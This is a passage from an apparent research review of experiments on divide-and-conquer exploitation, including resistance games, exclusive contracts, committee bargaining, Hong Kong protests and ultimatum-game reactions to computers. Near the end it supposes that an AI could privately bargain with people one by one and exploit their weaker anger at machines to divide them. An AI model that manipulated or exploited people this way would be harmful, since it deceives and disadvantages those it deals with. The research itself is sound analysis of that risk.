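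To measure how often people give a particular reason, researchers have coders sort the messages into categories and then check whether the coders agree. Simple agreement is misleading for rare categories. If two coders each mark 2 percent of messages as expressing concern for others, they will agree on about 96 percent of all messages even if they choose at random. Jacob Cohen's coefficient, which Cason and Mui cite, corrects for this:

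κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two coders in this example agreed on 98 percent of messages, κ would be about 0.49, because each coder would have marked only half of the messages the other marked. Counts of rare statements are therefore less reliable than counts of common ones, such as proposals to challenge or acquiesce.

If responders seldom mentioned the victim's welfare, that would be some evidence that sympathy does not explain resistance. Someone who gives up money out of sympathy for the victim might be expected to mention him, especially when she has to persuade the rest of her group to give up theirs. It would be weaker evidence against anger as an explanation. In Cason and Mui's model, a social type only has to want a transgressing leader to lose, and a member who proposes to teach the leader a lesson expresses no concern for anyone's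 welfare. Coders would have to count hostility to the leader separately to test the anger explanation.

People may also leave their real motives unsaid. In a repeated game, people can argue for resisting on selfish grounds, since a leader who gets away with robbing one responder may rob the other next. A member who is moved by fairness might still use that argument because it is more likely to convince the rest of her group. The instructions in these experiments are also usually neutral, and people choosing between options labeled X and Y may not think of their choices as right or wrong.

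If fairness motivates only a minority of beneficiary groups, one would also expect statements about it to be rare. Suppose that beneficiary groups resist 15 percent of the time, always for reasons of fairness, and that somebody says so in a third of those cases. Concern for fairness would then appear in only 5 percent of the groups' discussions, and in a far smaller share of individual messages, even though it motivated every act of resistance.

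If most responders care about fairness and only need help to coordinate, they should mention it often once they can write freely, whether or not they go on to resist. Silence about fairness would therefore be stronger evidence against that idea. A beneficiary in a single encounter has no earnings in later periods to protect, so her conversations with the victim would be a better place to look for concern about fairness and for the effect of having made a promise.

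## Contract and bargaining experiments in which talk helps the exploiter

In the resistance game, conversation between the responders made exploitation unprofitable, but the leader took no part in it and could not respond by paying the beneficiary more. In other experiments, the exploiter can do one of these things. A seller who wants to keep out a competitor can raise his payment to one customer if he expects the customers to talk, and a committee member who proposes how to divide a budget can first talk to each voter in private. Talk protects people much less in these experiments, and sometimes it costs them money.

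### Paying one buyer to keep out a rival

In an exclusive contract, a customer promises to buy from only one seller, usually in return for a payment. Chicago School economists argued from the 1950s onwards that a seller could not profit from using such contracts just to shut out a more efficient rival. They reasoned that customers would demand more for giving up the rival's low prices than the seller could gain by keeping prices high.

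The economists Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley found an exception in 1991, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston developed it in 2000. Suppose the rival can cover its fixed costs only by selling to both of two buyers. The seller then needs only one buyer's signature to keep the rival out. He compensates that buyer and exploits the other, since he can now charge both the monopoly price.

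Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, turned this model into a laboratory game with the following payoffs in points, where x is the payment that the seller offers each buyer for signing:

| Buyers' choices | Seller | Buyer A | Buyer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse, the rival enters | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Only A signs | 500 − x(A) | 165 + x(A) | 165 |
| Both sign | 500 − x(A) − x(B) | 165 + x(A) | 165 + x(B) |

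The rival's entry is worth 335 to each buyer, and keeping the rival out is worth 450 to the seller before he pays the buyers. Compensating both buyers would cost him 670, which he cannot afford, but he can afford to compensate one. If he offers A 336 and B nothing, A earns more by signing, whatever B does. A then ends up with 501, B with 165 and the seller with 164.

If the seller has to offer both buyers the same amount x, and x is below 335, the buyers face a stag hunt. A buyer who signs gets 165 + x for certain. A buyer who refuses can expect 165 + 335p, where p is the probability that the other buyer also refuses, so refusing is better when p is above x/335. When Boone and colleagues required equal offers, sellers offered 194 on average. At that offer, a buyer should refuse only if she thinks the other is at least 58 percent likely to refuse as well.

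Refusing together is more attractive here than in the resistance game. It gives the players the highest total, 1,050 points compared with 830 when the seller keeps the rival out, and both buyers gain from it unless one of them has an offer above 335, whereas a beneficiary in the resistance game always loses money by joining the victim. However, refusal does not deter the seller. Joint resistance cuts a leader's payoff from 6 to 0, but a seller whose offers both fail still gets 50, no less than if he had let the rival in without trying to keep it out, so he has reason to keep looking for better offers.

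### What sellers achieved when buyers could not talk

Boone and colleagues ran the game in Copenhagen with 198 students, who each kept the same role for twenty rounds. As in Cason and Mui's random-matching sessions, the experimenters regrouped people every round within sets of nine. The buyers could not communicate. In two treatments the seller approached both buyers at once, and in the other two he approached the second buyer only after learning whether the first had signed.

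| Seller's offers | Rival kept out | Average paid for signatures when it was | Seller's average earnings | Two buyers' combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Different offers, made at once | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| One after the other, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| One after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

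In the first two treatments, buyers turned down about two-thirds of all offers, but the seller usually won because he needed only one buyer to sign. The difference between those treatments is not statistically significant, so the freedom to favour one buyer gained the seller little by itself. Sellers with that freedom made a true divide-and-conquer offer, above 335 to one buyer and almost nothing to the other, only 27 percent of the time. They earned 119 on average from these offers, compared with 208 when they offered both buyers moderate amounts, between about 36 and 235, and relied on them failing to coordinate.

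Divide-and-conquer earned sellers so little partly because favoured buyers refused 29 percent of offers above 335, even though signing gave them more whatever the other buyer did. Refusing could mean giving up very little. If a buyer turns down 340 and the other buyer refuses too, her refusal lowers her own payoff by 5 points, raises the other buyer's from 165 to 500 and lowers the seller's by 110. In the resistance game, a beneficiary has to give up 2 to raise the victim's payoff by 5 and lower the leader's by 8. Some of these buyers may have refused for the same reasons that beneficiaries resist, though others may have misread the payoffs.

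Approaching the buyers in turn worked much better for the seller, and in theory it should have cost him almost nothing. The first buyer knows that if he refuses, the seller can pay the second one 336 points, so he should sign for a single point. But first buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less, and sellers offered them over 180 on average. Boone and colleagues compare this with the rejection of low offers in the ultimatum game. Once the first buyer had signed, sellers offered the second almost nothing. If the first refused, more than half of sellers offered the second over 335.

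Two buyers who decide simultaneously can still resist the seller if each trusts the other to refuse. When the seller approaches them in turn, the first buyer knows that if he refuses, the seller can outbid him. Boone and colleagues suggest that antitrust authorities should be on high alert when a firm staggers its contracts this way, since a firm has no reason to do so if its contracts serve efficiency.

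### Talk between buyers

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, studied a game with one seller and two buyers, in which the seller could choose among four payments. In some treatments the seller had to offer both buyers the same payment, and in others he could offer them different payments. In some treatments, after receiving the offers, the buyers could tell each other what they intended to do. These messages were cheap talk, and in theory they should not have changed how often the seller kept the rival out.

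When the seller had to treat the buyers alike, talk reduced exclusion and led to more generous offers. Without talk, buyers often failed to refuse together, although doing so would have benefited both. These results agree with experiments on messages in ordinary stag hunts.

When the seller could discriminate, talk between buyers led him to make more divide-and-conquer offers. When buyers could talk, a seller who could discriminate also kept the rival out more often than one who had to treat buyers alike. Because buyers could talk in both cases, this comparison does not show that talk made exclusion more common. Boone and colleagues attribute the difference to how well talking buyers coordinated against equal offers. Talk seems to have protected buyers less when the seller could respond by favouring one of them.

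The payoffs in Boone and colleagues' version show why the seller would respond in this way. Their sellers did best with moderate offers because each buyer doubted that the other would refuse. Suppose talk removes this doubt, so buyers always refuse together when both gain from it. Moderate offers then earn the seller only 50, and his best choice is to pay one buyer 336. If favoured buyers refuse such offers 29 percent of the time, as they did in Copenhagen, and the other buyer never signs, the seller averages about 131 and the buyers about 763 between them. Without talk, the seller averaged 166 and the buyers 755.

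On these assumptions, talk lowers the seller's earnings but gains the buyers almost nothing, because the seller stops exploiting their doubts and pays one of them off instead. The buyers' earnings also become much less equal. Whenever the offer succeeds, one gets 501 and the other 165.

Landeo and Spier also varied who set the payments. In some sessions, a human seller chose the offers and earned nothing if both buyers refused. In others, a computer copied a human seller's offers from an earlier session, and the buyers knew the offers came from a computer. When buyers could talk, they were more likely to let the seller exclude the rival if a person had chosen the offers. Landeo's later review, *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (2015), suggests that a human seller can prompt feelings of fairness and reciprocity that a faceless rival does not. If so, a payment from a person can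 make the recipient more loyal to the payer.

The seller can also keep each buyer's offer secret from the other. In the working-paper version of their study, Landeo and Spier (2008) found that secrecy reduced the seller's power to exclude the rival profitably. A likely reason is that a public offer to one buyer discourages the other from holding out. Suppose the seller offers A 200 and B 50. If B can see A's offer, he may expect A to sign and so accept the 50 while he can. If B sees only his own offer, he may suppose that A's is just as low and that they can both hold out.

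Boone and colleagues' results fit this less well. In a further treatment, sellers made secret offers to both buyers at once. They kept the rival out about as often as with public offers, and paid significantly less to do so than sellers who had to offer both buyers the same amount. When sellers approached buyers in turn, hiding the first offer from the second buyer made no significant difference. But in earlier sessions, where everyone first played the version with equal offers, approaching buyers in turn raised exclusion only if the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues think those subjects had got used to buyers doing well under equal offers and were harder to divide afterwards. Secrecy does not consistently help either side in these experiments.

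*Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) added a fourth player to represent the would-be entrant, who made no decisions and earned money only if both buyers refused the seller's offers. When the entrant could write freely to both buyers after they had received their offers, the buyers refused together more often and sellers made more generous offers. The buyers could not reply, so the entrant could plead with them but not bargain. The victim in the resistance game is in a similar position when he urges the beneficiary to help, except that he can also act himself.

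Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the size of the market and always required the seller to make every buyer the same offer. The number of buyers had no significant effect on exclusion, but exclusion was less common when the seller needed a larger fraction of buyers to sign. Talk between buyers again reduced exclusion. The evidence that talk helps buyers therefore comes mainly from games in which the seller cannot make them different offers.

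### Private talk with the person who makes the offer

In majority bargaining, the exploiter can join the conversation. The standard model, by David Baron and John Ferejohn, describes a committee that divides a budget. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. Under majority rule in a committee of five, the proposer needs only two other votes and can leave the remaining two members with nothing.

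Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, used such committees at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 250 tokens to divide. If the members rejected a proposal, the budget shrank by 20 percent and the computer picked a new proposer at random. A self-interested voter who assumes all members have the same prospects in the second round expects a fifth of the remaining 200 tokens, so she should accept 40 now. The proposer should therefore offer each of two voters 40 and keep 170. Talk should not change this, because a voter who promises to accept less than 40 will not keep her word.

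Without communication, proposers kept an average of 110 tokens in the last five of fifteen games, far short of 170. When members could send messages to anyone they chose before the proposal, proposers kept 144, leaving the other four with 106 between them instead of 140. More experience did not raise the amount proposers kept. In a treatment with thirty games and no messages, they kept 105 in the second half.

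The messages show how talking helped the proposers. In the last five games, at least one voter named a price for their vote in 93 percent of the conversations, and voters started about three-quarters of all discussions of price. They sent nearly all of these offers privately. Proposers could mostly rely on the offers, since voters accepted 96 percent of proposals that gave them at least what they had asked for. A proposer without messages can't ask voters what they will accept, so he has to guess and may offer more than necessary to be safe.

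Voters also bid against each other. Proposers tended to choose the two who asked for least. Once Agranov and Tergiman took into account whether a voter was among those two, the amount she had asked for no longer predicted whether she would be included. Voters who had been left out of one winning coalition asked for less in the next game, and requests fell from around 60 tokens in the second game to around 50 in the last. Voters lowered a request within a single conversation in only about 5 percent of games, and they usually could not see what the others had asked for. Most of the competition came from people learning, from one committee to the next, that voters who asked for a lot got nothing.

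Voters could have used the messages to agree to hold out for more, but an agreement would have had to include at least three of the four. If only two agreed, the proposer could replace either of them with someone who would accept less. Voters also rarely appealed to fairness. By the end, fewer than 5 percent of subjects did so in any one game.

Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, repeated the experiment but required all five members to approve the proposal. The theory still predicts an advantage for the proposer, with 90 tokens compared with 40 for each of the others. The proposer took the largest share in more than 85 percent of accepted proposals without messages, but when members could send messages, more than 90 percent of accepted proposals gave everyone exactly equal shares. Messages also reduced delays from 44 percent of cases to under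 7 percent, and the share of the budget lost through delay from about 15 percent to 1 percent.

Under unanimity rule, members wrote mainly to the whole committee. They argued for equality in public messages and lobbied for themselves in private ones. Voters could not undercut one another, because the proposer needed every vote. The proposer could still learn how little each voter would accept by asking, as under majority rule, but talk lowered his share instead of raising it. Proposers' gains from talk under majority rule therefore probably required competition among voters, not just information about what they would accept.

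Under the same voting rule, how a group divides money can also depend on whether its members talk in private or in public. In Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2016), *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, committees of three bargained by majority rule. Members of some committees could talk only in private pairs, and members of others only in front of all three. Committees that talked in private more often split the money between two members and left the third with nothing, while those that talked in public more often divided it equally among all three.

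### Leaving one person out of the conversation

People can also use private talk against someone of equal standing, without a proposer's special powers. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2018), in *Talking Behind Your Back*, formed teams of three in which each member had 10 units to keep or invest. The experimenters multiplied the total investment by 1.8, and each member then divided a third of the result between the other two. Members could not assign any of it to themselves, so they had little reason to be unfair. In earlier sessions without talk, people divided the money fairly about 90 percent of the time. If everyone invests everything and divides equally, each earns 18.

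Abbink and colleagues then let two of the members, the partners, write to each other privately. The third, the lone person, could see that they were talking but could not read the messages. The partners used the channel over 95 percent of the time and proposed unfair divisions in about 70 percent of cases. About half the time, both gave the lone person nothing. By the last round, lone persons had cut their investment below 20 percent of what they had, and they earned about half as much as the partners.

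The partners profit from this collusion only while the lone person keeps investing. If all three invest everything and the partners give their whole shares to each other, the partners earn 27 each on average and the lone person earns nothing. Once he stops investing, he keeps his 10 and the partners earn 18 each, the same as if they had treated him fairly. The partners therefore have a reason to deceive him. In two further treatments, they could also write messages that he could read, and in one of these he could reply. Some partners deceived him by encouraging him to invest in the public messages while planning privately how to take his share.

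On the whole, however, public messages helped. Partners divided the money more fairly, and the lone person invested more, especially when he could answer. The partners still used their private channel more than 60 percent of the time, but were much less likely to use it to plan unfair divisions. The lone person also had a limited means of retaliation. When he had money to divide, he often gave it all to one partner, even when both had invested equally. He did this more often when he had no part in the conversation. Abbink and colleagues interpret this as revenge or as an attempt to turn the partners against each other.

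### Why talk helped the victims in the resistance game

These games differ from the resistance game in several ways at once:

| Game | Who talks | Whose cooperation the exploiter needs | Can he change his offer? | What the favoured person loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance game | The two responders | One of two responders | No | 2 of her 9, if the victim also challenges |
| Exclusive contracts | The two buyers | One of two buyers | Yes | Her payment minus 335, if the other buyer also refuses |
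| Majority bargaining | Mostly each voter with the proposer | Two of four voters | Yes | Her share minus about 40, if the proposal fails |
| Team of three | The two partners | The other partner | Yes | Nothing in that round |

The cost of refusing does not explain the contrast. In the team experiment, either partner could have treated the lone person fairly at no cost to herself in that round, but half of the time neither did. In the resistance game, beneficiaries have to pay to resist, yet conversation persuaded many responders to resist. Refusal also achieves more in the resistance game than in majority bargaining, where a voter who rejects an unfair division only passes the budget, reduced by a fifth, to another proposer, who will probably leave two people out as well.

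In the bargaining experiments, talk favoured the proposer under majority rule and the voters under unanimity, so the number of people the exploiter needs matters a good deal there. It does not explain the difference between the seller and the leader in the resistance game, because the seller needs only one buyer and the leader needs only one of the two responders to acquiesce. The leader is at a disadvantage because he cannot use talk to find out which responder is cheaper, or respond to it with a better offer. The seller can make a better offer and can afford to, since excluding the rival is worth 450 to him and one buyer costs 336. The leader would have little to spare even if the rules let him pay more.

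The explanation that best fits all four games is that people tend to keep their word to those they have talked to. Responders who had promised each other they would resist did so far more often than other pairs, voters honoured the prices they had quoted to the proposer, and partners carried out the plans they had made against the lone person. In every game, they could have broken their word without penalty. If this explanation is right, talk helps the victim when he is in the conversation and the exploiter is not. It is an inference from experiments with different players, stakes and rules, since nobody has varied only who talks to whom across all of these games.

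In the one-word resistance treatments, leaders could at most read what the responders wrote to each other. An experimenter could test what happens when the leader can message each responder privately, as an AI could if it talked to people one by one, and ask what each would accept for not resisting. Both responders would have reason to bid low, because a responder earns 9 as the beneficiary and 2 as the victim. If they behaved like the voters in Agranov and Tergiman's committees, the leader might not have to share anything, because a responder he neither takes from nor pays still has 8.

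## Larger groups, higher thresholds and evidence from outside the laboratory

The average rates of joint resistance hide very large differences between sessions. In the 50-period games with messages, responders jointly resisted 22.4 percent of divide-and-conquer transgressions on average, but the rate was 88.9 percent in one of the six sessions, zero in another, and between 5.7 and 15.0 percent in the other four.

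That average gives every session the same weight, although responders in the most successful session probably faced only nine transgressions after period twenty, while those in another session faced more than 80. The percentages that Cason and Mui published suggest that responders jointly resisted about 28 of some 240 transgressions across the six sessions, or 12 percent. This figure errs in the other direction, because groups that had already stopped their leader add hardly any cases.

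### What a few sessions can show

The table gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each treatment's average, counting each session as one observation. The interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals are approximate because most treatments had one or two sessions far above the rest.

| Groups | Messages | Sessions | Average joint resistance | Approximate interval | Sessions above 25% |
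|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | No | 8 | 7.1% | 0–14% | 0 |
| 50 periods | No | 6 | 14.0% | 0–28% | 2 |
| 8 periods | No | 6 | 8.4% | 2–15% | 0 |
| Random length | No | 6 | 9.5% | 0–20% | 1 |
| Random matching | Yes | 8 | 14.8% | 3–27% | 1 |
| 50 periods | Yes | 6 | 22.4% | 0–57% | 1 |
| 8 periods | Yes | 6 | 16.0% | 8–23% | 1 |
| Random length | Yes | 6 | 26.9% | 9–45% | 2 |

Three of the four intervals for games without messages end below the break-even rate of 25 percent, so exploitation very probably pays on average in those three cases. With messages, only the interval for the 8-period games ends below 25 percent. The session counts are stronger evidence that exploitation pays, because a single extreme session cannot distort them. In 44 of the 52 sessions, responders resisted too rarely to make exploitation unprofitable.

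Cason and Mui's rank test compares two treatments with six sessions each by, in effect, pairing every session in one with every session in the other and counting how many of the 36 pairs differ in the expected direction. They used one-sided tests because they expected messages and repetition to increase resistance and reduce transgression. At the 5 percent level, a one-sided test requires at least 29 pairs to differ in the expected direction, compared with 31 for a two-sided test, which also allows for an effect in the opposite direction.

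Several results would survive the stricter test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. For the fall in transgression when responders could send messages, the two-sided p-value is about 0.02 both under random matching and in the random-length games. For the fall in transgression when groups stayed together for 50 periods without messages, it is about 0.04. Other results become doubtful. The two-sided p-value is about 0.08 for the effect of messages on transgression in the 50-period games, and about 0.09 for their effect on joint resistance in the 8-period games. Even for the rise in first-period resistance from 25.0 to 80.6 percent, it is about 0.07. With so many tests, one or two would probably pass by chance. But messages lowered average transgression and raised average joint resistance under all four kinds of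 matching, which chance doesn't easily explain.

A difference between the two student populations could also look like an effect of repetition. Cason and Mui ran six of every eight random-matching sessions at Monash, but four of every six sessions at Purdue in most of the repeated-play treatments, and the random-matching data came from their earlier study. The estimates for messages mostly avoid this problem because the split between universities was the same with and without messages in the random-matching, 50-period and random-length games.

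The averages also leave out the first twenty periods, when people were still learning the game. This makes sense for measuring where behaviour settles, but it removes the opening of every 50-period game, when resistance was highest. People who meet a real exploiter may not get twenty rounds of practice. In the 8-period games, the cut falls halfway through the third game, so the later periods of a game, when resistance has faded, count slightly more than the early ones.

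### The replication record

Most of the evidence on this game comes from Cason and Mui. Rigdon and Smith replicated the effect of messages on transgression, but no other independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The findings on retaliation, shuffled labels and free conversation therefore rest on Cason and Mui's work alone. The 58 percent rate under free conversation most needs replication because it is much higher than the average in any one-word treatment.

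At least one extension, *Ideological polarization and collective resistance*, is under way or complete. The study is listed in a public registry of social science trials and builds on Weingast's account of divide-and-conquer. It concerns people divided over migration, gender, climate change, LGBTQ rights and the distribution of income and wealth. Cason and Mui's neutral instructions gave responders no reason to like or dislike each other, so their resistance rates may be too high for cases where the victim and the beneficiary are already political opponents.

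Anyone repeating the experiments would need to copy the procedure closely. *Best practices in replication* describes an attempt to replicate an experiment on the minimum-effort game, a coordination game in which everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort anyone makes. Subjects in the replication read the instructions on their own screens but did not hear them read aloud, so they could not be sure that everyone else had received the same information. The same omission could lower resistance in Cason and Mui's game, because a victim who doubts that the beneficiary understands the payoffs has another reason to give in.

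### A higher threshold for resistance

Ackert, Gillette and Rider (2011), in *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, studied groups of five that stayed together for eight or ten periods. In every period, each member received 25 francs, worth $5, and the leader demanded the same sum from each of the other four. They could pay any amount into a resistance fund. If the fund reached a threshold that everyone knew, nobody had to pay the leader; otherwise, all four did. Contributions were lost either way.

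The threshold was 13 francs for some groups and 29 for others:

| | Threshold of 13 | Threshold of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 9 | 6 |
| Demands | 84 | 60 |
| Median demand per person | 8 francs | 10 francs |
| Demands defeated | 56% | 33% |
| Defeated in the first five periods | 64% | 37% |
| Defeated in later periods | 48% | 30% |
| Leader's average earnings | $62.53 | $96.57 |
| Average earnings of each other member | $36.26 | $27.29 |

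The higher threshold made it more expensive to defeat a demand and required more than one member to contribute. With a threshold of 13 francs, a member facing a demand of 20 could pay the whole 13 herself and still save 7. With a threshold of 29, no member could pay the full amount alone, because each had only 25. Members defeated nearly all demands above 10 francs at the lower threshold but were less successful against such demands at the higher one.

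Ackert and colleagues conclude that leaders earned much more than theory predicts, but their prediction seems to count the payment from only one of the four members. With a threshold of 13, the predicted demand is 3 francs from each member, which the four have no reason to fight because giving in costs them 12 in total. The leader would then earn 25 + 12 = 37 francs a period, but actual leaders averaged about 33.5. With a threshold of 29, the predicted demand of 7 would earn the leader 53, but actual leaders averaged about 48. Leaders therefore seem to have lost money by asking for too much. They still earned more than the 25 francs they would have received by demanding nothing. A failed demand also left them with 25, so resistance deprived them of a gain but didn't punish them as it does in Cason and Mui's game.

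Members of these groups were often wrong about one another. Ackert and colleagues call the subjects' forecasts remarkably accurate because the average error in predicting the size of the fund was small. But when predicting whether the fund would reach the threshold, about 20 of the 75 subjects were right no more than 40 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some of the failures may therefore have come from misjudging what the others would pay, as well as from unwillingness to contribute.

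Resistance also depended on how the others saw the leader's position. In an earlier experiment by Mertins with a similar design, the leader started with nothing and people resisted little. Ackert and colleagues gave their own leaders the same 25 francs as everyone else because they suspected that Mertins's subjects had tolerated demands that made incomes more equal.

This leader could not divide the others because he had to demand the same sum from all four, and they all gained if resistance succeeded at a low enough cost. The closest comparison in Cason and Mui's game is a leader who takes from both responders, which they jointly resisted 69 percent of the time in the first ten periods. A rate of 56 percent is weak evidence of what would happen if the leader could excuse two members from paying and share the proceeds with them.

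The experiment also does not isolate the effect of group size, since every group had five people. Arithmetic suggests that the share of people needed for success matters more than their number, as Smith found for exclusive contracts. Suppose that each person independently joins with probability 0.6. If everyone must join, two people succeed 36 percent of the time, four people 13 percent and eight people less than 2 percent. A group of four succeeds 82 percent of the time if any two members are enough.

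The same arithmetic determines how many people a leader has to buy off. In a group of ten, he needs to pay only one member if all ten must resist to defeat him, but five if any six can do it.

### Protest marches in Hong Kong

A group that can succeed without some of its members is harder to divide, but each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found this tendency among people deciding whether to join a real protest. A week before Hong Kong's pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and how many others in the survey they thought planned to. About 17 percent planned to go, and the day before the march the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students.

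Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout when they learned the figure, and became less likely to march. About 1.4 percent of them went, compared with 3.5 percent of similar students who had not received the information. Students who had guessed too high lowered their estimates and became more likely to march. Of these, 7.3 percent went, compared with 0.9 percent of similar students who had not been informed. Economists call such decisions strategic substitutes, because each person does less when she expects others to do more.

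The effect has the same direction in both groups, but the number of marchers is small. About 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and the second comparison is between 18 of 248 informed students and 1 of 113 uninformed students. The decrease in the first group is significant only at the 10 percent level. Cantoni and colleagues checked their results by randomly reassigning the treatment 10,000 times and found similar significance levels. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

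They suggest three explanations. A student may think the march will be large enough without her. She may fear a crackdown, which students thought more likely at larger protests. Or she may want to show her commitment, which is easier when few others turn up. They did not ask students whether their own attendance would make a difference, so the first explanation remains untested.

That explanation cannot apply to Cason and Mui's game, where resistance succeeds only if both responders resist. Evidence that the other responder intends to resist should therefore increase resistance, just as the beneficiary's messages increased it among victims.

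In larger groups, the effect of good news depends on how many people are needed. In the earlier example of a group of ten in which any six can succeed, one member's decision matters only if exactly five of the other nine join. If each joins with probability 0.3, this happens about 7 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.56 it happens 26 percent of the time, and at 0.9 less than 1 percent. Good news therefore encourages people to join while success is doubtful, but gives them a reason not to join once success looks assured. If all ten are needed, each person's incentive to join keeps growing with her confidence in the others.

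Cantoni and colleagues expect their result to reverse in some protests. Where a regime suppresses every protest, a larger crowd lowers each person's risk, so people should be more willing to join when they expect others to. They think a reversal is more likely in a single uprising that will either topple a ruler or be crushed than in a long series of marches.

Friends may affect the decision to protest differently from strangers. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues offered randomly chosen students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, which they could do only by attending. The offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points. A year later, students who had received it were still about 5 points more likely to march, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed significantly.

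The lasting effect appeared mainly where the researchers had made the offer to at least half of the participating students in the same subject and year. Students in those groups also reported more new friendships with politically active people. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a friend's participation makes a march more enjoyable and easier to organise, while news about the wider population mostly affects how effective or risky people expect the march to be.

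This gives some support to Cason and Mui's argument that social contact helps people resist a ruler, even though repeated play alone did little in their experiments. Their subjects stayed together for up to 50 periods but had no chance to become friends. But neither Hong Kong experiment had a ruler who paid some citizens to stay at home, so they provide no direct evidence on whether friendship would survive such an offer.

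### Small stakes, student subjects and no violence

A beneficiary in Cason and Mui's experiments gave up about twenty cents by joining a successful challenge. Cason and Mui defend the small stakes by saying that subjects' total earnings considerably exceeded what they could otherwise have made in the time. Stakes were higher in Ackert and colleagues' experiment, where the average contribution was 4 francs, or 80 cents, and subjects earned $49.40 on average for about two hours. They resisted often, which suggests that resistance doesn't disappear when it costs more. But those subjects also had more to gain from success than a beneficiary does.

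Higher stakes might affect some motives more than others. If all payoffs were a hundred times as large, resisting would cost an angry beneficiary a hundred times as much and also take a hundred times as much from the leader, so in the linear model her choice would stay the same. A fixed dislike of breaking promises would matter much less. If a beneficiary would pay six cents to keep her word, that could change a decision about twenty cents but would hardly affect one about twenty dollars. People may feel more strongly about promises when more depends on them, but nobody has tested this in the resistance game.

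The laboratory subjects were students, and so were the participants in both Hong Kong experiments. Cantoni and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that students were important in Hong Kong's democratic movement. That is a good reason to study students in that movement, but not to generalize from them to older workers with families to support. Intentions can also differ widely from conduct. About 17 percent of the Hong Kong students planned to march and 3 percent did, although some may have stayed away because a well-known bookseller who was supposed to lead the march withdrew at the last minute.

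Violence is the hardest condition to reproduce. In Cason and Mui's game, united resistance always succeeds and costs each responder 1. If it instead failed half of the time, leaving the leader's choice in place, a beneficiary who was certain that the victim would challenge would need an anger coefficient a above 3/8 to join in, up from 1/4 in the standard game. If she also lost a further 5 units whenever resistance failed, a would have to be above 1, which means she would give up more than one unit of her own money to take one from the leader. Even a moderate punishment could therefore remove most of the resistance seen in the laboratory, unless it also made people angrier.

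Field experiments only partly fill this gap, because researchers cannot ethically send people into danger. Bursztyn and colleagues chose a legal march that had been peaceful in every previous year, and judged the risk of attending to be no greater than that of daily life.

Experimenters also reply that causes are hard to isolate in field evidence. Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020), in *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?*, studied the threat of overthrow in the laboratory because its causal effect is almost impossible to identify in real political systems. Cason and Mui similarly argue that the laboratory let them create conditions that don't exist elsewhere, such as hiding a resister's identity from the leader. These are good reasons to trust comparisons between treatments, but weaker reasons to trust the rates themselves, which also depend on the stakes, the subjects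 and the penalties for failure.

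## How people respond to unfair offers from machines

In the resistance experiments, the leader was always a person. A beneficiary who gave up 2 to help defeat him may have been angry at him for behaving badly, and she may be less angry at a computer program that does the same thing. If so, an AI could divide people more easily than a human leader could, even with the same payments.

### What a small loss of anger would do

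Suppose that a beneficiary values each unit taken from a human leader at 0.3 units of her own money. Joint resistance costs her 2 units and the leader 8, so it is worthwhile for her if she values each unit taken from the leader at more than 1/4. At 0.3, letting the exploitation stand is worth 9 − 8 × 0.3, or 6.6, to her, and joint resistance is worth 7, so she resists if she is sure that the victim will. If the value drops to 0.2 because the leader is a machine, letting the exploitation stand is worth 7.4, which is more than 7, so she does not resist.

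Her anger has fallen by a third. The same fall would change the decision of anyone who started between 0.25 and 0.375. Someone who started at 0.5 would still resist, but only if she were at least 60 percent sure that the victim would challenge, up from 33 percent.

The effect on the overall rate depends on how many people are close to the threshold. Suppose victims always challenge and beneficiaries' values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Then 58 percent of beneficiaries resist a human leader and about 38 percent resist a machine, which is still enough to make exploitation unprofitable. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, 17 percent resist a human leader and nobody resists a machine.

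The victim is still a person, however, so a beneficiary's sympathy for him and reluctance to break a promise to him need not weaken. At a value of 0.2, anger contributes 1.6 of the 2 that she needs. She would make up the remaining 0.4 if she valued each unit of the victim's income at just over 0.07 units of her own, or if she would pay just over 0.4 to keep her word.

### Low offers from computers

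Most of the evidence on anger at machines comes from the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, asked people for the smallest share they would accept. They would accept less when chance determined the split than when the person keeping the rest chose it. Another person received the rest in both cases, so inequality alone cannot explain the difference.

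In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to proposals for splitting $10. Each responder saw ten offers that seemed to come from ten different people and the same ten offers from a computer, although the experimenters had set all of them in advance. Responders rejected 47 percent of the $2 offers and 61 percent of the $1 offers from people. The published test statistics imply that they rejected only 16 percent of the computer's $2 offers and 34 percent of its $1 offers (6 and 13 out of 38). The anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, also responded more strongly to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from the computer.

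Rejecting a $2 offer costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, which closely matches the beneficiary's choice. Someone moved only by anger should therefore reject at the same threshold of 1/4 in both cases. Responders rejected the $2 offer about a third as often when the proposer was a computer as when it was a person. The two choices differ, though, because the responder had received a bad offer herself, while the beneficiary has received a good one.

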